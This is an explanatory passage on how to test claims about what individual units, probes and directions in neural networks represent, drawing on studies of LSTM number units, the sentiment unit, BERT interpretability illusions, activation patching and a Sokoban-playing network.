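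They then checked 18 measures by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and seeing whether the score fell. Five measures passed, including correlation, the Jaccard index and F1, which combines precision and recall. Perhaps the most common method, judging a label only by the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, failed, and a match list has the same problem.

F1 still has to be compared with a baseline. It is 0.49 for the three units in the table, but a unit that was on in every phrase would score higher, at 0.67, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. The correlation between the three units and the label is 0.28, while a unit that is always on has no correlation with the label.

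### When 45 matches out of 50 is good evidence

Suppose an analyst has only the match list, and 45 of its 50 entries are noun phrases. If half of the eligible ranges are noun phrases, 50 random ones would include about 25, and almost never as many as 45. If 85% are noun phrases, 50 random ones would include about 42 or 43, and 45 or more about 22% of the time.

The base rate of noun phrases depends on what the search allows. Noun phrases make up 51% of the 106,978 phrases that Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz counted. In their data, prepositional phrases and the markers of subordinate clauses are mostly one word long. If a search for longer matches excluded both groups completely, the share of noun phrases would rise to 66%. Counting stretches of text that aren't phrases would lower the share, and most stretches aren't, because they start or stop in the middle of a phrase. The analyst can estimate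 the base rate by drawing 50 random ranges that meet the same conditions as the matches, including length, and labelling the ranges and the matches by the same rule.

Units that score high against random ranges may still be responding only to particular words. To check, the analyst can run a search that ignores the network and ranks stretches of text by how similar their word vectors are to those of *the old mill*. If 44 of its 50 results are noun phrases, the network's units add almost nothing beyond word similarity. They would still vary with noun phrases, but perhaps only because they react to words like *the*.

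Words that occur in both noun phrases and verb phrases allow a more precise test. *Offer* is a noun in *the new offer* and a verb in *will now offer*. If the units are on at *offer* in 70 of 100 noun uses and 20 of 100 verb uses, the difference must come from the context, because the current word is the same. The units might only be responding to whether *the* or *will* came two words earlier.

### Testing 1,300 units at once

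An analyst without a particular unit in mind may test all of them, which means 1,300 tests for two layers of 650 units each. If no unit is related to noun phrases, but each test has a 1% chance of passing a unit by mistake, about 13 units will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that none will pass is about two in a million. Testing for ten properties instead of one would give about 130 false positives.

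If 40 units pass, about a third of them could be flukes, and their plots won't show which. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 1% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0008%. This keeps out nearly all flukes but also loses many real patterns. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of flukes among the units that pass. It ranks the units by p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if the unit had no connection with the property. To keep the expected share of flukes to 10%, it accepts the top 40 units if the weakest of them has a p-value of at most 40/1,300 × 0.1, or about 0.003.

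Testing on new text is often the simplest way to filter out flukes. If the analyst tests the 13 flukes again at the 1% level on a separate text, an average of 0.13 will pass.

All of this assumes that the 1% error rate is accurate, and on running text it often isn't. A unit may hold its value for dozens of words, and so may a property such as being inside a quotation. Two series that change this slowly can line up by chance far more often than the usual formulas predict. The analyst can estimate the real error rate by sliding the labels along the text, say by 10,000 words, and repeating the test. This preserves the long runs in both series but breaks any true link between them. In a very long text, even a tiny correlation can pass the test. With a million independent observations, a correlation of 0.003 would pass at the 1% level, although it accounts for less than a thousandth of a percent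 of the variation. Analysts therefore need to report the size of the effect along with the p-value.

Tests made in an interactive tool are hard to count. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, warn that such tools let people test many hypotheses in a few clicks, and that existing ways of limiting false discoveries don't directly apply. Benjamini–Hochberg, for example, needs a complete list of p-values, but an LSTMVis user chooses each search after seeing the last and probably doesn't count a glance at a plot as a test. Zhao and colleagues built new control procedures into their own data exploration system. With LSTMVis, an analyst could explore one part of the text freely and hold back another part, unseen, for testing the final hypothesis.

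Correcting for multiple comparisons guards only against chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They found apparent responses because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper describes a similar exercise with BERT, a widely used transformer language model, using randomly set weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and looked for correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive. Several correlations appeared statistically significant. A correction removes such weak correlations, but a simple probe on the same activations also achieved some accuracy in held-out tests.

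Random weights scramble the input without necessarily erasing it, so a probe may still detect words such as *awful* in a network that has learned nothing. The paper therefore recommends repeating each analysis on a randomly initialised network and comparing the results. If a noun-phrase pattern is just as strong in an untrained LSTM, it reflects the text and the architecture rather than training.

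### One unit, different meanings in different texts

An accidental pattern can recur in new text from the same source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) discovered this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* when they studied what single units in a trained BERT represent. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the network and recorded 768 final-layer activations for each, at a marker that BERT uses to represent the whole sentence. They then read the ten sentences with the highest activation for a given unit.

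For unit 221, the answer depended on the collection. They give examples from three of them.

| Collection | Sentences | Examples among the top sentences for unit 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set | 58,645 | Events, each starting with a date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Somebody takes out an object, such as a business card |

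The fourth collection was a random sample of 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia. An analyst with only the Quora questions would have had good reason to label this unit "song meanings", and more Quora questions would probably have confirmed the label.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen unit. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, a mixture of all 768 activations with random weights, and some contained ten random sentences from one collection. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not how they were chosen. A pattern had to appear in at least three sentences and could be a shared topic, a phrase or just a similar length.

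| Choice of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Each collection has only five to eight units, but the gap between the first two rows and the last is large, so the annotators weren't just imagining the patterns. Patterns in the top sentences also covered about 6.8 of the ten sentences on average, compared with 5.1 in the random sets.

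However, the random directions did as well as the units, so a readable list of top sentences is no evidence that a unit means more than an arbitrary mixture of units. The patterns also differed between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four collections.

The first of their three explanations is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from based on its activations, so the top sentences for one unit come from different regions of BERT's space in each collection.

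That explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. Their second explanation is that sentences with similar activations tend to be about similar things. If the most extreme sentence along some direction is about a song, its neighbours probably are too, and they will also score highly. The ten sentences then share a topic even though the topic doesn't become more common as the unit's activation rises. To test this, they compared the top sentences with each sentence's nearest neighbours in the full space. The two groups had more similar distances when the annotators had found a pattern than when they hadn't (average overlap scores of 0.026 and 0.010). The difference was clear for the four collections together, but could have been due to chance in each of the two Wikipedia collections.

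The third explanation is that people see patterns too easily. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Some directions had a stable connection with particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences by a unit's activation, divided them into five equal groups and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. If the groups were in random order, this would happen 1.7% of the time. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the pairs of word and unit showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections, but random ordering would produce that for only about one pair in 13 million. So a few units do track something general, but most of the steady trends in one collection don't carry over to all the others.

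These results concern whole sentences in a transformer, and the percentages may differ for phrases in an LSTM, but the same remedy applies to both. An analyst who found noun-phrase units in newspaper text should also test them on novels or conversations. If the pattern fails there, the claim should be limited to newspapers, where it may still hold. The blind comparison would suit LSTMVis too. An analyst could mix the match list for the chosen units with lists for randomly chosen units before asking anyone what the matches have in common.

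When units are named using ready-made labels, the names can depend on which labelled pictures are used. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used an automatic method to name 123 units of an image network twice, once from each of two labelled sets of pictures. For 60 of the units, the two names were very different. One unit was named "pool table" using the first set and "horse" using the second. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the sets are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the pictures in one set and 0.5% in the other.

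### Probes and rival hypotheses

The tests so far examine a fixed group of units. A probe can search all the units in a layer at once, so it can also find distributed codes. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema turned to probes after plots of a small network had given them only hints (*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, 2017).

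Their network was a GRU with 15 units that read arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time and predicted the result. The expressions contained whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and brackets. At least two strategies can work out such an expression from left to right. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total of everything so far and tracks whether the brackets have reversed the sign. A recursive strategy works out the current bracket separately and stores earlier results until the bracket closes. For (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the two strategies give the following values.

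| Just after reading | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | the last bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative strategy | 5 | 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Recursive strategy | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 | −1 |

Both strategies reach the right answer, so the network's output doesn't show which one it uses, but they require different numbers in memory at each step. Hupkes and colleagues trained one probe to predict the cumulative values from the hidden state and another to predict the recursive values. Each probe was linear, so it could only multiply the activations by fixed weights and add the results. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, longer than any in the network's training, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another probe predicted whether the network should currently be adding or subtracting, with 93% accuracy on expressions of this length.

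Testing both hypotheses with the same kind of probe is a strength of this design, because a probe powerful enough to find anything would have found both. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the network's own linear output layer computes the value of the whole expression, which is also the last cumulative value. Training may therefore have made cumulative values easy for any linear probe to read.

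The probes for the cumulative strategy also did badly on expressions such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))), where all the brackets close at the end. These should be easy for that strategy because they don't require recalling an earlier sign after a bracket closes. The predicted values also changed gradually at every symbol, whereas a true running total changes only at a number. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network roughly approximates the cumulative strategy. They also treat a probe's high accuracy as an indication that the network computes the information, which is more than a probe can show.

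### Checking what the probe itself has learned

A probe is trained on labels, so it may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. For example, it can label parts of speech by recognising the current word in the hidden state and memorising that *the* is a determiner and *walk* is usually a verb. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorising.

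A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. *Walk*, for example, might always be a preposition. Storing these random labels would not help a network, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the label for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang applied the test to ELMo, a language model with two layers of LSTMs that read text in both directions. They compared a linear probe with a small network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. As a baseline, they passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained LSTM.

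| States | Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The two probes on layer 1 are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the one with a hidden layer also gets 92.8% of meaningless labels right, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely changed its accuracy on real parts of speech (97.2%) but lowered its accuracy on the meaningless labels to 80.6%. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random parts of a probe during training, didn't reliably help.

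With a linear probe, the untrained LSTM came within a percentage point of ELMo, so an accuracy of 97% is weak evidence of what ELMo's LSTM layers had learned. On accuracy alone, layer 2 looks slightly worse than layer 1 and hardly better than the untrained LSTM. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 2 makes individual words harder to identify, so a probe there has to rely more on information about parts of speech. The control scores are consistent with this explanation.

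They also show why selectivity is hard to interpret. A probe can memorise labels for words only if it can identify the words, so the control score depends on the network's states as well as on the probe. High selectivity can therefore mean that a property is easy to read, or just that the words are hard to identify. In the table, the same linear probe's control score ranges from 65.2% to 75.7%. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced a trained model with a random one, and argues from this that the control task doesn't isolate the probe's own ability.

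*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is not much like the real one. In real language, *walk* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task every word has one fixed label. A look-up table can therefore solve it without training, by returning the label each word had before and the most common label for any new word. Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies one to part-of-speech labels, and a survey by Barez and colleagues presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy.

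A probe is less likely to succeed by memorising words when the pattern depends on memory, such as an open quotation. A probe that receives one hidden state can't see whether a quotation mark appeared 30 words earlier, so if it detects one correctly, the state must contain some trace of it. The untrained network is the more useful baseline here, because an LSTM with random weights may also keep traces of recent words.

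If a group of units beats the base rate and the word-similarity search on new text, survives a correction for 1,300 tests, holds in a second corpus, and supports a simple probe that does much better than it would on an untrained network, the analyst can claim co-variation and decodability with some confidence. These results don't show that the network uses the units, because a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero could pass every one of these tests. Hupkes and colleagues found a similar case in their GRU, where units 1 and 12 both changed sharply when the network had to switch from adding to subtracting. The output layer gave unit 1 a clear negative weight, but unit 12 had almost no direct effect on the answer. Unit 12 might still have influenced later steps through the recurrent weights, which ablation could test.

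## Testing whether the model uses the pattern

To find out whether a network uses a unit, an analyst has to change the unit's value while the network runs and measure the effect on the output. Karpathy and colleagues reported units that track quotations and line position, but did not test them this way. In other recurrent networks, later researchers have changed units that track grammatical number, the sentiment of a review and planned moves in a puzzle.

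### Ablation, clamping and patching

Ablation means fixing a unit at one value, usually zero. In the opening worked example, the quotation unit had a hidden state of 0.59 just before the closing mark. Suppose its output weight is 3 for the quotation mark and 0 for every other word. It then adds 0.59 × 3 = 1.77 to the mark's score, which multiplies the mark's odds by exp(1.77), or about 5.9. If the intact network gives the mark a probability of 40%, setting the unit to zero at that step lowers it to about 10%.

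Ablating the unit at a single step removes only its direct effect on the next prediction. If the analyst ablates it at every step, the gates also lose the unit's signal that a quotation is open, so the network might process the closing mark as another opening one. The result also depends on which vector the analyst changes. Zeroing the cell state erases the memory, but zeroing the hidden state leaves the memory in the cell state, so it can reappear when the ablation stops.

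The analyst should measure something that the pattern ought to affect. For a quotation unit, the probability of a closing mark inside quotations is a better measure than average accuracy over a whole text, because closing marks make up very little of the text. The analyst should also check that unrelated predictions stay about the same, and repeat the ablation on other units as a control. If ablating any unit lowers the probability of a closing mark by the same amount, the result is not evidence that this unit has a special role.

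Clamping means holding a unit at a chosen value to push the output in some direction. An analyst could hold the quotation unit at 0.59 in text with no open quotation and measure whether a closing mark becomes more likely. A unit can pass this test even if the network would perform just as well without it. As a control, the analyst clamps other units at values that are equally extreme for them. If the output is free text, someone also has to judge it without knowing which setting produced it.

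Activation patching replaces a unit's value with the value it had on another input. For example, the analyst runs a language model on *the boys near the car* and stores the unit's activation, then runs the model on *the boy near the car* with the stored value in place of the new one. If the model then assigns *greet* a higher probability than *greets*, the unit's value was enough to change the verb's number. The two inputs should differ only in the property of interest, because the patch can also transfer anything else that differs between them. As a control, the analyst can patch between two sentences with plural subjects, which should not change the verb's number.

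In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) measure the effect of a patch by how much it changes the difference between the scores of two possible answers. If *greets* leads *greet* by 3.0 before the patch and by 0.6 after it, the patch has removed 80% of the lead. If a patch removes more than 100%, the other answer is ahead. The researchers also count how often the preferred answer changes, but they rely on this less because several parts of a network often contribute to the same answer, so a patch to one part might halve the lead every time without changing any answer.

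### Two units for singular and plural

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) used ablation to find out how a network makes verbs agree with their subjects. In *the boy near the cars greets the guy*, the verb has to match *boy*, although *cars* is closer. The network was an existing LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, with no extra training on agreement. The researchers gave it each sentence up to the verb and counted it correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

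They generated the sentences from short lists of nouns, verbs, adverbs and prepositions, using seven structures of increasing difficulty. Where a second noun came between the subject and the verb, they tested every combination of singular and plural, with 600 sentences for each. They also used natural sentences from a corpus. Then they fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and ran the tests again.

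Only two units had an exceptional effect. The table shows selected results, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Words between subject and verb | Subject | Noun between | Intact network | Unit 776 ablated | Unit 988 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | None | 100% | – | – |
| *openly and deliberately* | Plural | None | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| *openly and deliberately* | Singular | None | 98.7% | – | 82% |
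| *near the car* | Plural | Singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| *near the cars* | Singular | Plural | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| *near the car kindly* | Plural | Singular | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| *near the cars kindly* | Singular | Plural | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| Natural sentences | Mixed | Mixed | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so without unit 776 the network could no longer handle a plural subject followed by a singular noun. It could barely handle the reverse without unit 988. Each unit mattered for only one grammatical number, so Lakretz and colleagues named 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit.

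A test of 1,300 units should produce some flukes, but chance can't explain drops this large. With 600 sentences, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about two points, and the largest drop was 44 points. The sentences reuse a small vocabulary, so they aren't 600 independent tests. However, the same two units stood out in several structures, and the key findings recurred when the researchers retrained the model from other random starting weights and with other settings. They ablated every unit, so the other 1,298 also served as a control.

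Ablating a single unit did no noticeable harm in the easy sentences, where the verb followed the subject directly or after one or two adverbs. To find out why, Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe to predict the subject's number from all the other units when the network read the subject, then applied it to later words. They used only sentences in which the two nouns differed in number. The probe still worked for several words, but became systematically wrong around the second noun. These other units seemed to track the number of the latest noun, which is enough when that noun is the subject.

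A second ablation confirmed that the network uses some of these units. The researchers simultaneously ablated ten units whose output weights differed between singular and plural verbs. Accuracy on the easy sentences fell significantly more than it did for 1,000 random groups of ten. An analyst who tested only single units on easy sentences would have wrongly concluded that no unit mattered for agreement.

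The natural sentences could also have misled an analyst. Ablating the plural unit lowered accuracy on them from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating the singular unit had no comparable effect. Lakretz and colleagues take this as a reason to use carefully constructed sentences, because the natural ones mix many types. If a tenth of the natural sentences had a singular subject followed by a plural noun, a 33-point drop on those would lower the average by only 3.3 points, too little to appear in the table.

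### How the network stores the number until the verb

Ablation shows that the network needs the two units for the harder sentences, but not how the units work. To find that out, Lakretz and colleagues plotted each unit's gates and cell state, averaged over the sentences in each condition.

When the network reads a singular subject, the singular unit's forget gate closes, clearing the old value, and its input gate opens, letting in a negative candidate value. Over the following words the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so a plural noun such as *cars* can't overwrite the stored value. The output gate opens just before the verb, when the network needs the number. The plural unit does the same for plural subjects.

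The input gate doesn't close completely until two words after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number. The delay probably also increases the stored value's magnitude. Just before the verb, the singular unit's cell state is below −1. A single candidate value couldn't produce this, because candidate values lie between −1 and 1.

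When the subject is plural, the singular unit's input gate stays closed at the subject and its forget gate clears the cell, which should leave the cell's value close to zero. Ablating the unit by fixing it at zero then changes very little, which would explain why the ablation affected only sentences with singular subjects.

The stored number affects the prediction through the output weights. The singular unit has negative weights for singular verbs and positive weights for plural ones. It stores a singular subject as a negative value, so it raises the scores of singular verbs. With invented numbers, an activation of −0.7 and weights of −0.5 for *greets* and +0.5 for *greet* would add 0.35 to the score of *greets* and subtract 0.35 from that of *greet*, which would double the odds of *greets* against *greet*. For comparison, the researchers checked two arbitrary units, whose weights did not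 separate singular verbs from plural ones.

The gates need some signal that the main verb hasn't arrived yet. Lakretz and colleagues looked for it by training a regression model to predict, from all the units, how many phrases were still open at each word. They chose sentences in which this number didn't simply rise with a word's position. The regression explained 85% of the variation, and a few units had unusually large weights in it. Ablating these units together reduced accuracy more than ablating random groups of the same size, both on the natural sentences and on most of the sentence types with a second noun.

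One of them, unit 1150, had a particularly clear pattern. Its activation rose between the subject and its verb and dropped right after the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between the two. Of all the units, 1150 also had the largest weights into the forget and input gates of both number units, positive for the forget gates and negative for the input gates. So while unit 1150 is active, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which protects the stored number. When its activation turns negative at the end, it does the opposite and lets the number units take in a new number.

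This account of unit 1150 fits the weights and the plots, but the ablation evidence for it is weaker than for the number units. Unit 1150 was not one of the two units that stood out when ablated alone, and ablating the whole group can't show how much 1150 contributed. Lakretz and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would be to clamp unit 1150 to a negative value between *boy* and *cars* and check whether the number units then switch to plural.

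They also noticed that the number units almost always held the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suspect that the units tracking the latest noun sometimes outweighed the number units. So even a unit the network clearly uses doesn't determine the answer by itself.

### The sentiment unit

Clamping produced the best-known claim about a single unit in a language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character. This training used no sentiment labels. They then used the network's final cell state after each review as the input to a simple sentiment classifier, and noticed that one unit contributed far more than the rest.

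On IMDB film reviews, this unit's final values formed two separate peaks, one for positive and one for negative reviews. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to mean that the unit held almost all of the sentiment information the model had kept.

To test the unit's influence on the output, they held it at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. They print five samples for each setting, with sentences such as "Best hammock ever!" at 1 and "A waste of time and money." at −1. They report that all the negative samples contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones, such as "Great little item."

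The negative samples are stronger evidence than the positive ones. The training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews, so the network would probably have written mostly positive reviews without clamping. Radford and colleagues don't give a success rate, and they don't print samples from the unclamped network or clamp any other unit. A fuller test would generate, say, 1,000 reviews per setting, including one setting with no clamping and several with other units clamped, and have people rate their sentiment without knowing which setting produced them. Even so, the samples make it likely that the unit can influence the sentiment of what the network writes.

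Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much the sentiment classifier needed this unit. They trained new classifiers on all the units in Radford and colleagues' network, on every unit except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone.

| Reviews | All units | Sentiment unit removed | Sentiment unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film review sentences) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
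| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit lowered the classifier's score by at most 0.66 points, so the other units contained nearly everything the classifier needed. The researchers also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than a classifier using only the sentiment unit. The comparison favours the random groups because they give a classifier 100 numbers instead of one, but the result still contradicts the idea that nearly all of the sentiment information is in one unit.

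However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs. The language model had already processed each review with the unit working normally, and the unit could have affected all the others through the recurrent weights. Their result therefore shows that sentiment can be decoded from other units, but not that the language model could predict text as well without this one. Testing that would require ablating the unit while the model processes reviews and measuring how much worse it predicts the text, especially words such as *great* and *awful*, which neither study did.

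Another of their experiments suggests that "sentiment of the review" may be too broad a label for what the final state contains. When they added the word *Wonderful* to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford set, the accuracy of the classifier with all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. With *Terrible*, it fell to 72.16%. Averaging the cell states over the whole sentence almost eliminated these drops, so the final state depends heavily on the last few words. This agrees with Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as an estimate of local sentiment, although the experiment used the whole state and not just that unit.

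### When an intervention gives the wrong answer

Redundancy is the most common reason for missing a unit's role. If two units each store the subject's number and either is enough, ablating one changes nothing, so an analyst who tests them separately will dismiss both. Analysts can address this by ablating groups of units and comparing the effects with those of ablating random groups of the same size, as Lakretz and colleagues did. A network with 1,300 units has 844,350 possible pairs and far more groups of ten, so the analyst needs a reason to choose a particular group. Similar output weights are a good reason, because units that raise or lower the scores of the same words can substitute for each other.

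Ablation can also make a useless unit look important, because zero may be a value that the unit never takes. Suppose a unit varies at random between 0.7 and 0.9. It carries no useful information, but the rest of the network has adjusted to a constant contribution of about 0.8. Setting the unit to zero removes that contribution and may disrupt many predictions. Fixing it at its average of 0.8 avoids this.

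An average value can also be unrealistic. The sentiment unit's values had two peaks, so their average could fall between the peaks, where values are rare. Replacing the value with one recorded on a randomly chosen text guarantees a realistic value for that unit. Its combination with the other units can still be unrealistic, for example if two units are normally equal and the analyst changes only one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push a network into states outside its natural range. This can be harmless or can distort the conclusion, depending on how the network responds to such states. An analyst can at least measure how far each altered state is from the nearest recorded ones, and put less trust in an effect that appears only when the distance is unusually large.

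Later parts of a network may compensate for an ablation. Makelov and colleagues cite research on large language models in which normally inactive components take over when another component is ablated. This is harder to detect than ordinary redundancy because the backup is inactive in the intact network, so a plot of its activity there doesn't reveal its role. Suppose unit A adds 2 to the score of the right verb, and unit B adds 2 only when A is inactive. Ablating A leaves the score unchanged, even though A contributed the full 2 points in the intact network.

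The analyst can expose this by ablating A while holding every later value, including B, at what it was in the intact run. The score then drops by 2. In a recurrent network, the analyst would also have to hold the same units fixed at later steps. This method measures only A's direct effect, and it can create combinations of values that the network never produces. It helps to report the result both with and without the later values held fixed.

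The most surprising problem arises when an analyst patches a direction, which is a weighted mixture of units, instead of whole units. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network that copies a number from its input to its output. It has three hidden units. For an input x, their values are x, 0 and x, and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third unit carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, although changing it could affect the output.

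An input of 3 gives hidden values (3, 0, 3), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If an analyst runs the network on 3 and copies in only h₁ from the run on 5, the hidden values become (5, 0, 3) and the output stays at 3. Copying only h₂ changes nothing either, because it is zero in both runs. But patching the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally raises their sum from 3 to 5 by adding 1 to each. The hidden values become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The patch has the same effect on the output as copying h₃, but leaves h₃ unchanged. It does this because the difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output by itself, has activated h₂, which is normally zero.

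They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a transformer language model. The test sentences were like *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to*, where the right answer is *Mary*. They searched for a direction that represents which name comes first, in a block of the network that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. An automatic search for the direction with the greatest effect found one that removed 46.7% of the right answer's lead.

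Three further tests suggested that the model doesn't normally use this direction. When they cut out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output, the patch removed only 13.5% of the lead. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. When they replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even larger effect. For comparison, they ran the search on the main channel through which the model's layers pass information. That direction removed 140.7% of the lead, and 127.5% after they cut out a similar part, so its effect didn't depend on a part that the network doesn't use.

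Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition can count even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They also argue that the examples from real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. When the tiny network is described using different axes, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal, so calling it an illusion depends on treating the original units as the real parts.

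This dispute matters less for an analyst who patches whole LSTM units. In the tiny network, copying h₁ and h₂ in full has no effect, separately or together. The risk comes with fitted directions, including the features that sparse autoencoders learn, and is greatest where many directions have no effect on later computation. The GPT-2 block has 3,072 values and passes on only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no such effect. In an LSTM layer with 650 units that predicts 50,000 words, every direction probably affects the predictions through the output weights, though some may have very little effect.

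### Planned moves in a Sokoban network

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error from rewards. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers first looked at the network's activations, much as a user of LSTMVis would, and then tested their labels by intervening on the network.

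The network's three LSTM layers have 32 channels each. A channel is like one unit repeated at every square of the board, so an analyst can draw its activations as a picture of the board. Two earlier studies had used probes to find the network's future moves in its hidden states and had changed those states to alter its behaviour: Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The new study found that many single channels were readable without a probe. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which a box will later move right.

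The researchers inspected all 96 channels by eye and labelled 59 as path channels, which hold the future route of a box or the player. Of the other 37, some hold the next move or the positions of objects, and 21 had no pattern the researchers could name.

The researchers ablated a channel by setting its value from the previous step to zero and letting the network recompute it from the current picture of the board and the other channels. This removes the information the channel carries over from earlier steps, but keeps its activations closer to those seen in training than a permanent zero would. Ablating all 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. To account for the difference in group size, the researchers also ablated 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%, so the larger effect of the path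 channels is not only due to their number.

The ablation results support the division into path channels and others, but not the label on each channel. They would have been the same if the researchers had confused "left" with "right" throughout. So the researchers also edited the activations according to the labels to try to make the network choose a different move, and measured how often it did over 10,000 moves.

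| What the researchers edited | Network made the intended move |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next move, pooled over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Channels for the future path of boxes | 86.3% |
| Channels for the future path of the player | 53.2% |
| Direction found by a probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Direction found by a probe for player moves | 20.7% |

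If the labels were wrong, edits based on them would have produced the wrong moves, so the high scores support the labels for the next move and for the paths of boxes. The score for the player's path is lower because the channels for that path affect the move only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't limit the test to those moves. Editing the channels directly worked better than editing along the probes' directions. Taufeeque and colleagues say this is because the probes gave some weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

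The channels for the next move were among the 37 whose ablation did little damage, yet editing them controlled the move almost perfectly. The ablation erased only what each channel carried over from the previous step, and the network can recompute its next move from the stored path. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the small drop that the network makes little use of these channels.

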